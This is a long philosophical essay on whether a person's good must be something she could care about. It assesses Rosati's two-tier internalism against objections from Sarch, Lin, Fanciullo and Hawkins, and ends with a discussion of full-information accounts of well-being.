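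A third possibility is that "ought" is prudential. A person prudentially ought to do whatever would be best for her among the things she can do, so by definition she can do what she ought. But it may not be best for her to *care* about what is best for her. People who strive for happiness often fail to get it, and J. S. Mill thought that the only happy people were those with their minds on something other than their own happiness. If caring about happiness would prevent a person from being happy, she prudentially ought not to care about it, however good happiness would be for her. Rosati should find this objection hard to resist, because the examination candidate in her own example is more likely to succeed if she doesn't care about succeeding.

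But Sarch treats care as something a person adopts for its results, and "ought to care" can also mean that something merits care. When we say that a widower ought to grieve, for example, we may mean that his loss merits grief, even if grieving will do him no good. In this sense, happiness could merit a person's concern even if she would be wise not to dwell on it. Mill's observation then doesn't refute Premise 1, which becomes fairly plausible. It would be strange to tell a woman that something was good for her in itself but did not merit any concern from her.

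Premise 2 is the problem on this reading. The widower may be too numb with shock to feel anything, but we still think his loss calls for grief. Similarly, a joke can deserve a laugh even if one of the listeners has no sense of humour. An objective-list theorist will think much the same about the man who cannot care about friendship. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is most convincing where we would blame people for not doing as they ought, because it seems unfair to blame someone for what he couldn't help. But we need not blame a man for failing to appreciate what is good for him. So the argument needs different senses of "ought" to make premises 1 and 2 plausible.

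One can also doubt whether people ought to care about their own good in any sense strong enough for the argument. Sarch accepts that they prima facie ought to, because they would probably be less happy and successful if they didn't. That gives a person a reason to care about her good in general, but not about each thing that belongs to it, and the argument concerns particular things.

Infants make the doubt more serious. Being warm and comfortable is good for a newborn baby, but there is nothing that a newborn baby ought to care about. One might reply that the parents ought to care about it for the baby's sake, and more generally that what is good for someone is what anybody concerned for her ought to want for her. This is a natural view, and it would cover babies and adults alike. But the principle that "ought" implies "can" would then show only that the people concerned for her can want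 the thing for her, not that she can want it herself.

Even if both premises were true, much would depend on what "can" means. People cannot start to care about things at will. A woman who finds chess boring can't simply decide to love it, and if "can" required that ability, hardly anything would be good for her unless she already cared about it. In simple internalism, however, she "can" care about anything she would care about after brain surgery. That makes premise 2 easy to accept, but only because the principle no longer excuses anyone. Jack would not be comforted to hear that he can care about Wagner because an imaginable operation would make him do so.

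In the ordinary sense of "can", a woman can come to care about chess if steps open to her, such as taking lessons, would lead her to care about it. The principle is plausible when "can" means this, and it would exclude lobotomies that nobody is in a position to perform. But it would also exclude too much, because the sleepless father at his daughter's wedding can take no step that would let him care, before the ceremony is over, about being there. It would follow that being there cannot be good for him, the kind of verdict that led Rosati to reject strict internalism. Rosati needs a sense of "can" that disregards lack of sleep but not lack of a lobotomy, and the principle gives her no way to draw that line.

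Anomaly uses the same principle to defend Williams's claim about reasons. The principle fits that claim better, since reasons bear directly on what people should do. But even if the defense succeeds, a conclusion about well-being follows only if whatever is good for a person gives her a reason, and an objective-list theorist can reject that premise.

Rosati also offers a version of the argument for two-tier internalism, which Sarch says has the same faults. This version also has to appeal to more than ability. Suppose Jack could come to love opera, but only through indoctrination that he would find contemptible whenever he was calm and clear-headed. He is still able to come to love it, so to reach the endorsement condition, Rosati would have to add that nobody ought to care about a thing if he could come to care about it only in conditions whose authority he rejects. That is an attractive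 limit on what we may demand of people, but an objective-list theorist will ask why it should also limit what can benefit them.

### Persons as self-governing creatures

Rosati's fifth argument appeals to autonomy. She thinks that the good of any creature must suit its nature, and that the capacity for rational self-government is central to the nature of persons. A person's good must therefore be able to enter into her self-government, and it can do so only if she is capable of caring about it. Otherwise she could not rationally pursue it, promote it "or simply cherish it" of her own accord. Sarch, who thinks this argument has a better chance than the other four, sets it out as follows:

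1. If X is good for a creature, then X suits that creature's nature.
2. If X suits the nature of a rational, autonomous creature A, then A could decide for herself, without undue outside influence, to pursue X.
3. If A could decide this, then A is capable of caring about X.
4. So if X is good for a rational, autonomous creature A, then A is capable of caring about X.

Sarch's counterexample to premise 1 is Mark, who takes great pleasure in torturing small animals. Therapy and drugs have not changed him, and only massive brain surgery would stop him from wanting to do it. Sarch thinks Mark would be better off without this fascination, even apart from the trouble it gets him into. Yet refraining from torture would fit very poorly with his nature, so something can be good for a creature without suiting its nature.

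The example is weaker than it seems. Mark's habit is plausibly bad for him as a means, because his neighbours object to it, but it is hard to see why merely refraining from torture would be good for him in itself unless one already thinks that a person is better off for being less cruel. The example also takes Mark's "nature" to be his individual temperament, whereas Rosati's premise concerns his nature as a person, a creature capable of governing himself. An incurable compulsion can hardly count as part of that. Sarch also suspects that, beyond obvious cases such as a fish out of water, people judge that something suits a creature's nature just when they judge that it is good for the creature. If he is right, Rosati cannot use judgements about what suits someone as independent evidence. But the suspicion fits badly with his own example, which works only if the two judgements differ.

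The step in premise 2 from self-government to a person's good looks weaker. Flight is central to the nature of swallows, but not everything good for a swallow has to enter into its flying, since it also has to eat, keep warm and raise its young. Persons likewise have capacities other than self-government. They feel pleasure and pain, and they become attached to one another long before they can deliberate. Sarch mentions in a footnote that waking up hungry suits his nature very well although he cannot choose to do it, but he doesn't pursue the example.

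Rosati can reply that self-government is the capacity that distinguishes persons, so their good must at least suit them as self-governing creatures. This could mean that a person's good must be compatible with governing herself, which would exclude a life of contented slavery but not everything she is unable to care about. A woman who can take no interest in science, for example, governs herself just as well if she happens to understand some. Or it could mean that every part of a person's good must be something she could adopt as an aim or cherish. That would give Rosati the conclusion she wants, but it doesn't follow from the fact that persons govern themselves, and it is close to internalism itself.

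People may accept the stronger claim because they rightly object to paternalism. Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation that would spare him years of pain. Most of us think the surgeon must respect his decision, and many also think he would have been better off with the operation. These judgments are consistent, because his autonomy gives him the right to decide even if he decides badly. An objective-list theorist can therefore object as strictly as anyone to forcing goods on people who don't care for them. He may add that people resent such treatment and that the resentment makes their lives worse.

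If the argument worked, it would prove more than simple internalism. A man who comes to care about money because someone lobotomised him hasn't done so of his own accord, so his caring would not satisfy premise 2. The argument also gives the endorsement condition its most natural defence. If a person sees no merit in the wishes of her fully informed self, even when she is thinking as well as she ordinarily can, she cannot guide her life by them without submitting to an authority she doesn't recognise.

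This argument has a narrower scope than the others because infants and animals do not govern themselves. Some philosophers accept one theory of welfare for them and another for adult humans. Fanciullo replies that we do not seem to mean something radically different by "good" when we say that happiness is good for a baby and when we say that it is good for ourselves. The division is particularly awkward for people who gradually lose the capacity for self-government. A woman with dementia may go on enjoying her garden for years. It would be surprising if, at some point in her decline, her enjoyment became good for her for an entirely different reason.

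### Whether the arguments add up

Several weak arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent. If each of Rosati's five arguments has a one in five chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two in three. But if all five depend on a single premise that has a one in five chance of being true, the chance that any of them is sound is at most one in five.

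Rosati's arguments are closer to the second situation. She admits that the metaphysical argument cannot reach the second tier without the argument about judgements. Each argument also depends on the assumption that a person's good must be able to guide *her*. Judgements about her good must move her, and its goodness must be a property that would attract her. It must be possible to justify her good to her, to require her to care about it, and to find a place for it in her self-government. An objective-list theorist denies this assumption and thinks that some facts about a person's good might guide only the people who look after her, or nobody.

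The arguments overlap only in part. Someone could, for instance, accept Mackie's objections to non-natural properties without having any view about guidance. But those objections do not support Rosati's view unless she also shows that a natural property of goodness would have to be motivational, and Foot's theory is a counterexample to that.

A defender of Rosati might regard the overlap as a strength. If one assumption explains both why judgements about our own good tend to move us and why it seems futile to tell someone that a thing she could never care about is good for her, we have some reason to believe it. This would be a good argument if there were no other explanation. But most people care about most of what benefits them, because it is pleasant, because they were brought up to want it, or because they want their lives to go well. These facts explain the usual cases without ruling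 out exceptions, and internalists and their opponents disagree only about the exceptions.

As Sarch acknowledges, his replies do not show that internalism is false. They leave internalists relying mainly on their original intuition that a person's good must fit her.

### Does fit require a favourable attitude?

In *Why should Welfare ‘Fit’?* (2017), Dorsey says that virtually everyone finds something plausible in the idea that what is good for a person must resonate with her, but that we have surprisingly little reason to believe it. He wants to keep the idea and sets out to start building a better argument for it. Kelley therefore lists him as both a defender of the constraint and a critic of Rosati's arguments for it.

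The word "fit" may make the constraint seem better supported than it is. Rosati says that a person's good must be "made for" her or "suited to" her, and Velleman finds it impossible to imagine a man saying that his good is not for him. These remarks suggest that a person's good must stand in some special relation to her, but they don't show that the relation consists in her having a favourable attitude towards it. A suit can fit a man perfectly even if he can't stand it. Objective-list theorists who appeal to human nature also think that a person's good suits her, because it develops capacities that she has and a stone lacks.

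Some uses of "good for" don't require the thing that benefits to have any attitudes. Rosati, in *Welfare and Rational Fit*, points out that "X is good for Y" can mean that X will keep Y in the condition its users want, as when we say that regular oiling is good for a bicycle. She sets this use aside to discuss welfare, and an internalist is right to do the same, since nothing matters to a bicycle. But the contrast with bicycles again leaves open whether people have welfare because they can care about things or simply because they can feel.

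Fanciullo accepts that there is something true in Railton's remark about alienation but thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong constraint from it. On the usual version, which he takes from Dorsey, a thing is good for someone only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude towards that very thing. Besides his complaint that valuing is too sophisticated an attitude to require of infants, Fanciullo objects that this makes the connection too direct. He imagines a man who spends his life enjoying eating, dancing, reading and playing, but never takes the relevant valuing attitude towards any of these experiences. The constraint implies that none of them was good for him, and so that his life was no better for him than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds this much harder to believe than that the man benefited at least a little.

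He compares this man with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. In her case he agrees that it would be intolerably alienating to insist that these things were good for her, and he thinks this is because nothing connected with them attracts her at all. He therefore proposes that a theory is unacceptably alienating if it implies that a thing can be good for someone who has no positive feeling in connection with it. He thinks hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could all adopt this constraint, although it would rule out a number of well-known theories.

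The man who enjoys everything is a better objection to Dorsey than to Rosati. Internalists such as Rosati can use a broad sense of caring that includes liking, and someone who enjoys dancing presumably likes it while he dances. He may therefore care about his experiences without valuing them. But Fanciullo's point about directness does bear on Rosati's view. A woman might love her evenings with her friends but have no attitude to having friends, because she has never thought about it. If friendship is good in itself, Fanciullo's constraint allows it to be good for her directly. Rosati's requires us to ask whether she would want it for her actual self under C, and whether she would care about that when clear-headed.

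Ann's case doesn't help us choose between the two constraints, because she has neither a direct attitude to her job nor any positive feeling in connection with it. The case of Samia, the newspaper writer, is more useful, because writing could satisfy both of Rosati's clauses without giving her any positive feeling, and so fail Fanciullo's test. Someone who is struck by how little Samia currently gets from writing has more reason to accept Fanciullo's constraint than Rosati's.

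Rosati's second tier does address a different way in which a life can be alien to someone. Someone indoctrinated by a cult, like the counterpart in Sarch's example, may delight in her chores and prayers and so be thoroughly engaged by her new life. Fanciullo's constraint doesn't imply that this life is good for her, but it also gives her no grounds for rejecting her indoctrinated wishes as a guide to her good. The endorsement condition does give her such grounds, provided that she would care nothing for those wishes when calm and clear-headed.

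## Things that seem good for people who could not care about them

None of Rosati's five arguments establishes two-tier internalism, so its plausibility depends largely on whether its implications for particular people are believable. Two kinds of people pose problems for it. Some would not care about a thing that seems good for them, even under conditions they trust. Others cannot reflect on such conditions at all.

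### Sarch's inconsistency argument

Sarch calls his main objection the Argument from Insatiability:

1. If two-tier internalism is true, then no theory of well-being is true.
2. Some theory of well-being is true.
3. So two-tier internalism is false.

He supports premise 1 by describing, for each of several theories, a possible person who would have no interest in what the theory counts as good.

He begins with a very short objective list, the Money Theory, on which only money is good in itself. Siddhartha has no interest in money. When calm and clear-headed, he cares about what he would want under certain privileged conditions, but even under those conditions he wouldn't want money for his actual self. Two-tier internalism therefore implies that money cannot be good for Siddhartha, while the Money Theory implies that it is. The same reasoning applies to a more plausible list, since someone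 could be indifferent to knowledge or friendship in the same way.

Objective-list theorists will not be troubled by this, because most of them reject internalism anyway. One might expect hedonism to do better, since pleasure is something people usually want. Sarch borrows a counterexample from Fred Feldman. After much soul-searching, Stoicus has decided that he never wants to feel sensory pleasure again. He is intelligent and reflective, he never acts in haste, and only hypnosis or brain surgery could make him want pleasure. The argument runs as follows:

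1. Hedonism implies that any pleasure Stoicus feels is good for him.
2. In ordinary optimal conditions, Stoicus cares about what he would want if he were more intelligent and better informed.
3. If he were, and expected to take his actual self's place, he would not want pleasure for his actual self.
4. So two-tier internalism implies that pleasure cannot be good for Stoicus.
5. So hedonism and two-tier internalism are not both true.

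A theory of well-being should hold for anyone there could be, so it doesn't matter whether anyone like Stoicus exists. Caring, in the broad sense, includes liking, and Stoicus would presumably like the taste of a ripe peach in spite of himself if he bit into one. But liking it wouldn't satisfy the first clause of Rosati's condition, which concerns what his better-informed counterpart would want for him. The counterpart could know exactly how the peach would taste and still not want him to enjoy it.

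Sarch argues that the desire theory does no better. He takes it to imply that a person benefits from the combination of wanting something and getting it. Stoicus Jr. has resolved that none of his ordinary desires should ever be satisfied, and he would stand by this if he were better informed. Two-tier internalism then implies that satisfying his desires cannot be good for him.

Finally, Sarch constructs a theory to fit Rosati's condition. On this theory, a person's good is the satisfaction of the desires she would have for her actual self under conditions that she cares about when calm and clear-headed. Under such conditions, a man named Jerry would want only love, knowledge, health and happiness for himself. He would not want "the satisfaction of desires that I would have under such conditions". So even this theory counts something as good for Jerry that two-tier internalism rules out. Sarch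 reports that he tried to think of a theory consistent with two-tier internalism and could not.

### What a desire theory counts as good

The cases of Stoicus Jr. and Jerry depend on Sarch's view of what benefits a person when she gets what she wants. Suppose Stoicus Jr. wants to meditate, and does. A desire theorist would naturally say that the meditation is good for him, rather than the combination of wanting to meditate and meditating. Sarch grants that a more enlightened Stoicus Jr. would want to meditate, so the conflict disappears on this version of the theory.

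Sarch rejects this version because he accepts the principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic features. If a woman wants an apple and gets one, the apple's being good for her depends on her desire, which is not an intrinsic feature of the apple. He concludes that intrinsic value must belong to a larger whole that includes the desire. In support, he quotes Ben Bradley, who argues that theorists of well-being are looking for the properties completely responsible for how well a life goes. Being an apple is not such a property, because an apple that nobody wants isn't good for anyone.

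However, as Hawkins notes in a footnote, "intrinsic value" can mean either the value a thing has because of its own features alone or the value it has as an end and not as a means. Sarch's principle is nearly true by definition in the first sense. But a person's good is what is good for her as an end, and a thing could be good for her as an end because of how it is related to her. Perhaps a joke is funny only because people are disposed to laugh at it, but the joke itself is funny, not the joke together with the laughter. Similarly, love might be good for Jerry because he would want it, even though his wanting it is not part of the benefit. A complete explanation of how well his life goes would have to mention what he would want, which should satisfy Bradley.

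If this is right, premise 1 is false. A theorist can say that love, knowledge, health and happiness are themselves good for Jerry because he would want them for his actual self under conditions that he cares about when clear-headed. This theory is two-tier internalism with "if and only if" in place of "only if", so the two are consistent. It may not be a good theory, since it implies that writing is good for Samia, who gets nothing from it, if her fully informed self would want it for her and she would care about that. But it is still a counterexample, because Sarch needed every theory to be inconsistent with Rosati's condition.

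The reply doesn't help hedonism or the Money Theory, because on those theories pleasure and money are what benefit people, and the counterparts of Stoicus and Siddhartha don't want them. It also doesn't help a desire theory based on a person's actual desires, since a man may long for a knighthood that he would not want for himself if he knew more.

### Accepting the result, or asking for less

Rosati could accept that these theories are false as they stand. Any necessary condition conflicts with the theories that leave it out. If promises bind only when people make them voluntarily, then every theory of promising that omits this is false, but we wouldn't count that against the condition. A hedonist persuaded by Rosati can say that pleasure is good for a person only if it satisfies both of her clauses, much as Kagan considered making objective goods depend on enjoyment.

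A hedonist who adds Rosati's condition must then say that nothing is good for Stoicus. An objective-list theorist who adds it can say that peace and quiet are good for him, but she too must say that pleasure is not, so his enjoyment of the peach does him no good at all. Many people will find this unbelievable, whichever theory of well-being they hold. The peach case is a better objection to two-tier internalism than the Argument from Insatiability, because it doesn't require any claim about all theories.

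Rosati might try to avoid the verdict by weakening the endorsement condition. Stoicus already satisfies that condition but fails the first clause, so weakening it would help only by letting more circumstances count as C, including some in which he would want pleasure. Suppose the condition required only that, when calm, he have no objection to being guided by what he would want under C. He might not object to being guided by what he would want after a month with people who enjoy their food, and after such a month he might want to enjoy his. Pleasure could then be good for him. But the less Rosati requires of his attitude to C, the more circumstances she admits. If she requires nothing, she has to admit hypnosis, and two-tier internalism becomes no more demanding than simple internalism.

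### Newborn infants

Newborn infants, unlike Stoicus, cannot think about what they would want if they knew more. Eden Lin argues in *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) that philosophers should test theories of welfare by what they imply about newborns. He thinks that if a theory is false of newborns, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if its author meant it only for adults.

Kelley explains that one of Lin's targets is the view that a thing is good for someone if and only if she believes it is. Newborns like some things and dislike others, but they surely have no beliefs about what is good for them, and yet they can clearly fare well or badly. Rosati doesn't require beliefs about what is good, but does require a person to care, under ordinary optimal conditions, about what that person would want under C. Even at her most alert, fed and dry, a newborn cannot care about that. Rosati's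 view therefore seems to imply that being warm cannot be good for her.

A defender might answer that ordinary optimal conditions include thinking rationally, so we should ask what the baby would care about if she could think rationally, as she will when she grows up. The grown woman would presumably want her infant self to be warm. But then what is good for a baby depends on the opinions of the adult she will become. Suppose a baby will grow up to be like Stoicus and, under any conditions she would then endorse, would want no pleasure for herself at any age. On this reading, her pleasure in being rocked to sleep is not good for her.

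It is more natural to restrict the condition to persons, creatures who are capable of reflecting on what to care about. Rosati's subject is, after all, the good of a person. Lin replies to this kind of restriction in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* (2016), where he counts Rosati among the philosophers who have proposed "sophisticated" theories, meaning theories on which nothing is good for someone unless she is related to it in a way that takes considerable psychological sophistication. For the sake of argument, he grants that such a theory might be true of adults and false of infants. He then describes a child called Baby:

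1. As a newborn, Baby fares very well because he has a great deal of pleasure and hardly any pain. (Lin assumes for the example that hedonism is true of newborns.)
2. Baby grows up, and his balance of pleasure over pain stays the same.
3. At some point he acquires the capacity that the sophisticated theory requires, such as the capacity to value things. The theory now applies to him.
4. For a while he doesn't use this capacity, and so values nothing.
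5. The theory implies that nothing is good for him during this time, so his welfare falls from very high to zero at best.

Lin finds it implausible that a child's welfare could collapse simply because the child gained a new ability. Lin concludes that the sophisticated theory isn't true of adults either.

This is a serious problem for a theory on which Baby must actually value things, but Rosati's condition concerns what a person *would* care about. When Baby first becomes able to reflect on his own good, he has probably never thought about what he would want if he were fully informed. But if someone explained the idea to him, he might well care about it, and a fully informed Baby would very likely want his actual self to go on enjoying himself. His pleasures can then be as good for him as they were before he could reflect on his good.

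But Lin's argument can be adapted. Suppose that from the day Baby can reflect, he would endorse only conditions in which he would want no pleasure. He still smiles, and his pleasures feel the same as before, but two-tier internalism implies that from that day they do him no good. A defender can answer that Baby has acquired a disposition to reject pleasure as well as the ability to reflect, and internalists think that a person's attitudes affect what is good for him. That explains why there is a change, but hardly why it should be so large. New capacities plausibly make new things good for a child, such as keeping a promise or finishing a difficult book. It is harder to see why they should also make something he still enjoys stop being good for him.

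According to Kelley, Dorsey explains these cases with what he calls the kinship relation. This is the favourable relation that anything good for a creature must have to it, and he thinks it differs from one kind of creature to another. Valuing creates the relation for creatures that can value things, but for a dog or a baby it is something else. Rosati could give the same explanation, with her two clauses in place of valuing. *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, a draft paper, proposes a similar view called Disjunctive Subjectivism, on which someone's welfare depends on her judgements about what is good or bad for her if she can make them, and otherwise on her desires.

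Restricting the condition to persons removes the newborn as a counterexample. It may also commit internalists to the view that well-being has two natures, depending on what they say about pleasure. If a baby's pleasure is good for her just because she likes it, liking is enough to make something good for at least some creatures. Internalists then have to explain why it stops being enough once the same creature can think about her life. Dorsey names the difference between babies and valuers, but saying that the relation changes doesn't explain why liking is no longer enough. Without that explanation, internalists who restrict the condition are committed to two natures.

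### A condition on the goods a person has now

Hawkins's rival condition applies to both babies and adults. She reaches it by correcting a simpler condition, under which a thing is intrinsically good for a person at a particular time only if the person has some positive response to it at that time. The response must be psychological and at least partly conscious, but it can be a pleasant sensation, an emotion or a considered judgement that the thing has value.

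The first correction concerns goods that last. A friendship may be good for a woman for thirty years, although she spends most of that time asleep or thinking about something else. Hawkins therefore also allows for what she calls an ongoing positive engagement, such as valuing the friend, which a person has even when she isn't thinking about it. This engagement must show in conscious responses from time to time. Hawkins doesn't say how often, only that requiring them constantly would be too strict and requiring just one would be too lax.

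The second correction concerns things the person knows nothing about. Many philosophers think that such things can benefit her, as when readers abroad come to love a novelist's work and the news hasn't reached her. The result is the condition that Hawkins calls SC3. A thing X is good in itself for a person A at a time T only if:

1. should A be aware of X at T, she either responds positively to it then or has a continuing positive engagement with it; and
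2. should A be unaware of X at T, she would have responded positively to it then if she had known of it.

The second clause changes only A's knowledge of X. It doesn't also make her fully informed, perfectly rational or different in any other way. Some theorists would drop this clause because they think that once a person can benefit from something without knowing about it, her psychology at the time no longer matters. Hawkins replies that, without the clause, a person could benefit from something she would regard as deeply bad if she found out about it.

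SC3 has no difficulty with newborns, since a baby who is warm and content is responding positively to being warm. It also allows that the peach is good for Stoicus, because on Hawkins's view he cannot help welcoming the pleasure. But if welcoming a sensation is what makes it a pleasure, then a pleasure consists of a sensation and a welcome, and SC3 would require people to welcome both. Hawkins agrees that it is implausible that people routinely welcome their own welcoming. She suggests the hedonist could say that the sensation at the core of the pleasure is what has value, and that it has value because we welcome it. The same move answers Sarch on Jerry's behalf, since it treats the attitude as the reason a thing is good and not as part of the thing.

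### The severely depressed man

The hardest case for SC3 is a man so depressed that he cannot respond positively to anything. He feels no pleasure and values nothing. His family loves him and is trying to get him into a good treatment programme. SC3 implies that nothing is intrinsically good for him at present, not even his family's love.

Hawkins doubts that anyone self-aware is ever so unresponsive, but she accepts the conclusion. Treatment is good for him as a means, because it could lead to a life with many goods in it. That gives him a reason to seek treatment, even if he can't recognize that reason, and it gives his family a reason to help him. They should also keep showing their love, since it may get through to him. Until it does, though, Hawkins thinks it literally does not benefit him. She adds that depression is so bad partly because it cuts people off from things that would otherwise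 be good for them.

The last remark is persuasive, but a comparison makes the verdict harder to accept. Suppose two men are equally numb for six months, and each man's wife sits with him every evening. The first man's wife does so because she loves him. The second man's wife stopped loving him long ago and is only waiting until he is well enough for her to leave. Neither man feels anything about his wife's company, and the second would feel nothing if he learned the truth. I expect many people would think the first man is at least slightly better off during those months. Hawkins has to say that he isn't, although the first man's prospects may be better.

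Two-tier internalism can allow that a clinically depressed man benefits from his wife's love even while he is unable to feel it. Ordinary optimal conditions exclude clinical depression, so the endorsement condition concerns what he would care about if he were not depressed. He would then presumably care about what he would want if fully informed, and his fully informed self would presumably want his wife to love him even while he couldn't feel it. Two-tier internalism doesn't imply that her love is good for him, but anyone who believes it is can accept the theory, whereas they would have to reject SC3.

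### Maud, Martha and the good they do not have

SC3 is a condition on realised good, meaning things that are good for a person now and so already make her life better. Hawkins contrasts this with potential good, which a person could have if her life went differently. At any time a person's life could continue in many ways, and Hawkins thinks the best is the one with the greatest surplus of intrinsic goods over intrinsic bads. Her best choice is whatever takes her towards it. Sometimes the best continuation would change her a great deal, and she may be unable to see anything good in the choice that leads there.

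To test whether a person must have at least some motivation to make the choice that is best for her, Hawkins suggests imagining someone who knows exactly what her life would contain and what it would be like to live it, but who need not think of that life as good. If we instead imagined someone who already *believed* the choice was best for her, that belief might motivate her. This would support judgement internalism, but it wouldn't show whether her motives are connected to her actual good.

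Hawkins takes the example of Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic, from Guy Fletcher. Maud avoids pleasure fairly successfully, and her attitude spoils most of the pleasures she stumbles upon. If hedonism is true, the best thing for Maud would be to start changing her religious beliefs to a form of religion that is friendlier to pleasure. Hawkins thinks that even if Maud learned how much pleasure this would bring her, she would have no motivation at all to do it.

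One could attribute this result to hedonism, so Hawkins offers a second case, which assumes that several kinds of things are good for people, including art, other achievements and relationships. Hawkins stipulates that the best life for Martha, the depressive artist, is one with the medicine. Hawkins thinks that the facts about this life are especially likely to leave Martha unmoved if she cannot identify with the woman who would be living it. Hawkins concludes that a person's potential good has no necessary connection to what motivates her.

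Neither case would persuade a determined internalist. An internalist about potential good can say that if Maud, fully aware of the facts, sees nothing in a life of pleasure, then it wouldn't be the best life for her and hedonism is false. He can reject the stipulation about Martha for the same reason. Like Sarch's cases, these show that his view conflicts with hedonism and with one common kind of pluralism. Hawkins gets better support from the more general thought, which is hard to deny, that people sometimes need to change in ways whose value they can appreciate only afterwards. A lonely man may find company merely tiresome, and be right that it would stay tiresome for the first few months, yet be much better off if he persisted.

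Hawkins allows that something can be a potential good for a person who is not attracted to it beforehand, but only if she would respond positively to it once she knowingly had it. Martha's relationships after the treatment could be realised goods only if she then responded positively to them. So the medicine can be the best choice for her only if it leads to things she will appreciate when she has them.

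### Does SC3 replace the two-tier view?

Rosati meant the endorsement condition for cases in which a direct attraction is missing, and she never claimed that Martha must currently be attracted to the medicine. If Martha cares about what she would want under C, she is indirectly connected to her potential good even while the medicine does not attract her. Hawkins therefore needs a separate argument against two-tier internalism, and she gives different arguments for realised and potential good.

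Hawkins argues that two-tier internalism is irrelevant to realised good, but she doesn't try to refute it there. Refuting it would take something that everyone agrees is good for someone now and proof that two-tier internalism rules it out, and she thinks it is incredibly difficult to know in any given case whether Rosati's condition is met. (The newborn seems to be a case that would refute it, unless Rosati restricts her condition to persons.) Two-tier internalism was meant to supply an indirect connection where a person doesn't respond to her own good. But SC3 implies that if a person is aware of something and has no positive response to it or engagement with it, then it isn't good for her now, so no indirect connection is needed.

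This argument is only as strong as SC3. One might well want to allow an indirect connection for the depressed man, and Hawkins can dismiss it only because she has already decided that his wife's love does him no good. Still, SC3 gives more believable verdicts than two-tier internalism about newborns, Samia's writing and the pleasures that Stoicus and Maud feel in spite of themselves. Of these cases, two-tier internalism does better only on the depressed man. SC3 should therefore replace two-tier internalism as a condition on the goods that people have now, perhaps in a version that counts such love as good for a depressed person.

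Potential good is different, because Hawkins thinks no condition is needed in place of Rosati's. Her objection that no single set of conditions is both reliable and acceptable to everyone has less force if each person may have her own set. But she also thinks we should not reject a theory of well-being merely because it fails to guarantee that Martha would want the right things under ideal conditions and would defer to those wishes now. The case of the lonely man suggests that she is right, since he might distrust every version of himself that had come to enjoy company and could still be better off for persisting.

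Yet Rosati's condition also bears on a question that SC3 leaves open: why should Martha give any weight now to a verdict about what would be best for her? Suppose her doctor tells her that life with the medicine is better than the life she has. Hawkins thinks that Martha would then have most reason to take it, whether or not she felt inclined to. If Martha asks why, the doctor can say that once she has taken it, she will be glad of the life it gives her. He may be right, but a cult recruiter could truthfully tell her the same thing. Rosati would have the doctor appeal instead to what Martha herself would want under conditions that she trusts when she is well and thinking clearly.

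## What a fully informed self would want, and whether that has authority

Many philosophers have accepted some full-information account, on which a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and reasoned faultlessly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls, Hare and Railton among those who have developed or endorsed one. He traces the idea to Mill's test of which of two things people prefer for its own sake when they are fully acquainted with both.

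These accounts are attractive because better information often seems to improve a person's desires. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) says he would stop wanting to drink what was in a glass if he learned it was poison. His wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

### The person and her adviser

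In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt imagined a person going over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, and asked which of her desires would survive. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him at the age of four might lose his aversion once he had taken in how rarely dogs bite. Brandt called the desires that would survive rational, and used them to explain what it is for something to be good.

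Railton's account has the feature that Rosati later put into the first clause of her condition. He imagined an idealised version of a person, who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. He then asked what this version would want the actual person to want if he were about to take that person's place. Philosophers often call the idealised version an ideal adviser, although the theory concerns how the person himself would respond if he knew more.

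Nora, for example, loves detective novels, but she is impatient, and halfway through each one she wants to turn to the last chapter. A fully informed Nora already knows how every detective novel ends, so she wants none for herself, since they leave her nothing to guess. But she knows how much the actual Nora enjoys guessing wrong until the end, and how flat the rest of the book seems to her once she has peeked. So she wants the actual Nora to read the book without knowing the ending, and to want to go on not knowing. Railton's formula avoids the result that the novel would do Nora no good, which would follow if her good depended on what the fully informed Nora wanted for herself. It also avoids the result that Nora would do well to peek, which would follow if her good depended on her own present wish.

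It is safer to identify a person's good with what the adviser wants *for* her than with what the adviser wants her to *want*. Rosati's examination candidate, for example, does better if she doesn't care about succeeding, so her adviser could want success for her without wanting her to want it.

On these accounts, the evening with the novel is good for Nora because her informed self would want it for her. This adviser is not an expert who detects what is good for her. Sobel stresses that, for a subjectivist, the right sort of desire grounds the truth about a person's good and does not merely track it.

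### Comparing lives from the inside

An adviser choosing between two lives for a person has to know what each would be like for the person living it. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that would include all the points of view a person would have in leading her possible lives. She doubts that anyone could occupy it.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for the local council. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. With her current values, conservation work would suit her, while police work would frustrate her because it leaves very little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably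 come to value conformity more and would not be frustrated.

Aneri's adviser can learn how police work feels to someone who dislikes taking orders and how it feels to someone who likes it. To say which career is better for Aneri, the adviser must also weigh conformity against self-direction, and she can't learn how to do that from familiarity with both jobs. She will recommend conservation if she weighs them as Aneri does now, but may well recommend the police if she weighs them as Aneri would after some years as an officer.

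The difficulty is greater when the lives call for different sensibilities. A BEARS review of Rosati's article considers the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own left on which to base a preference. The choice between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't raise this problem, because eating one instead of the other doesn't change a person's tastes.

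Sobel (1994) made a related point, complaining that the limitations full-information theorists remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, a mother's joy when her son walks in from a war depends on her not having known that he would come home. If she had known all along, she might still have been glad to see him, but she would not have felt the same joy, and she might also have been unable to tell how much that joy is worth.

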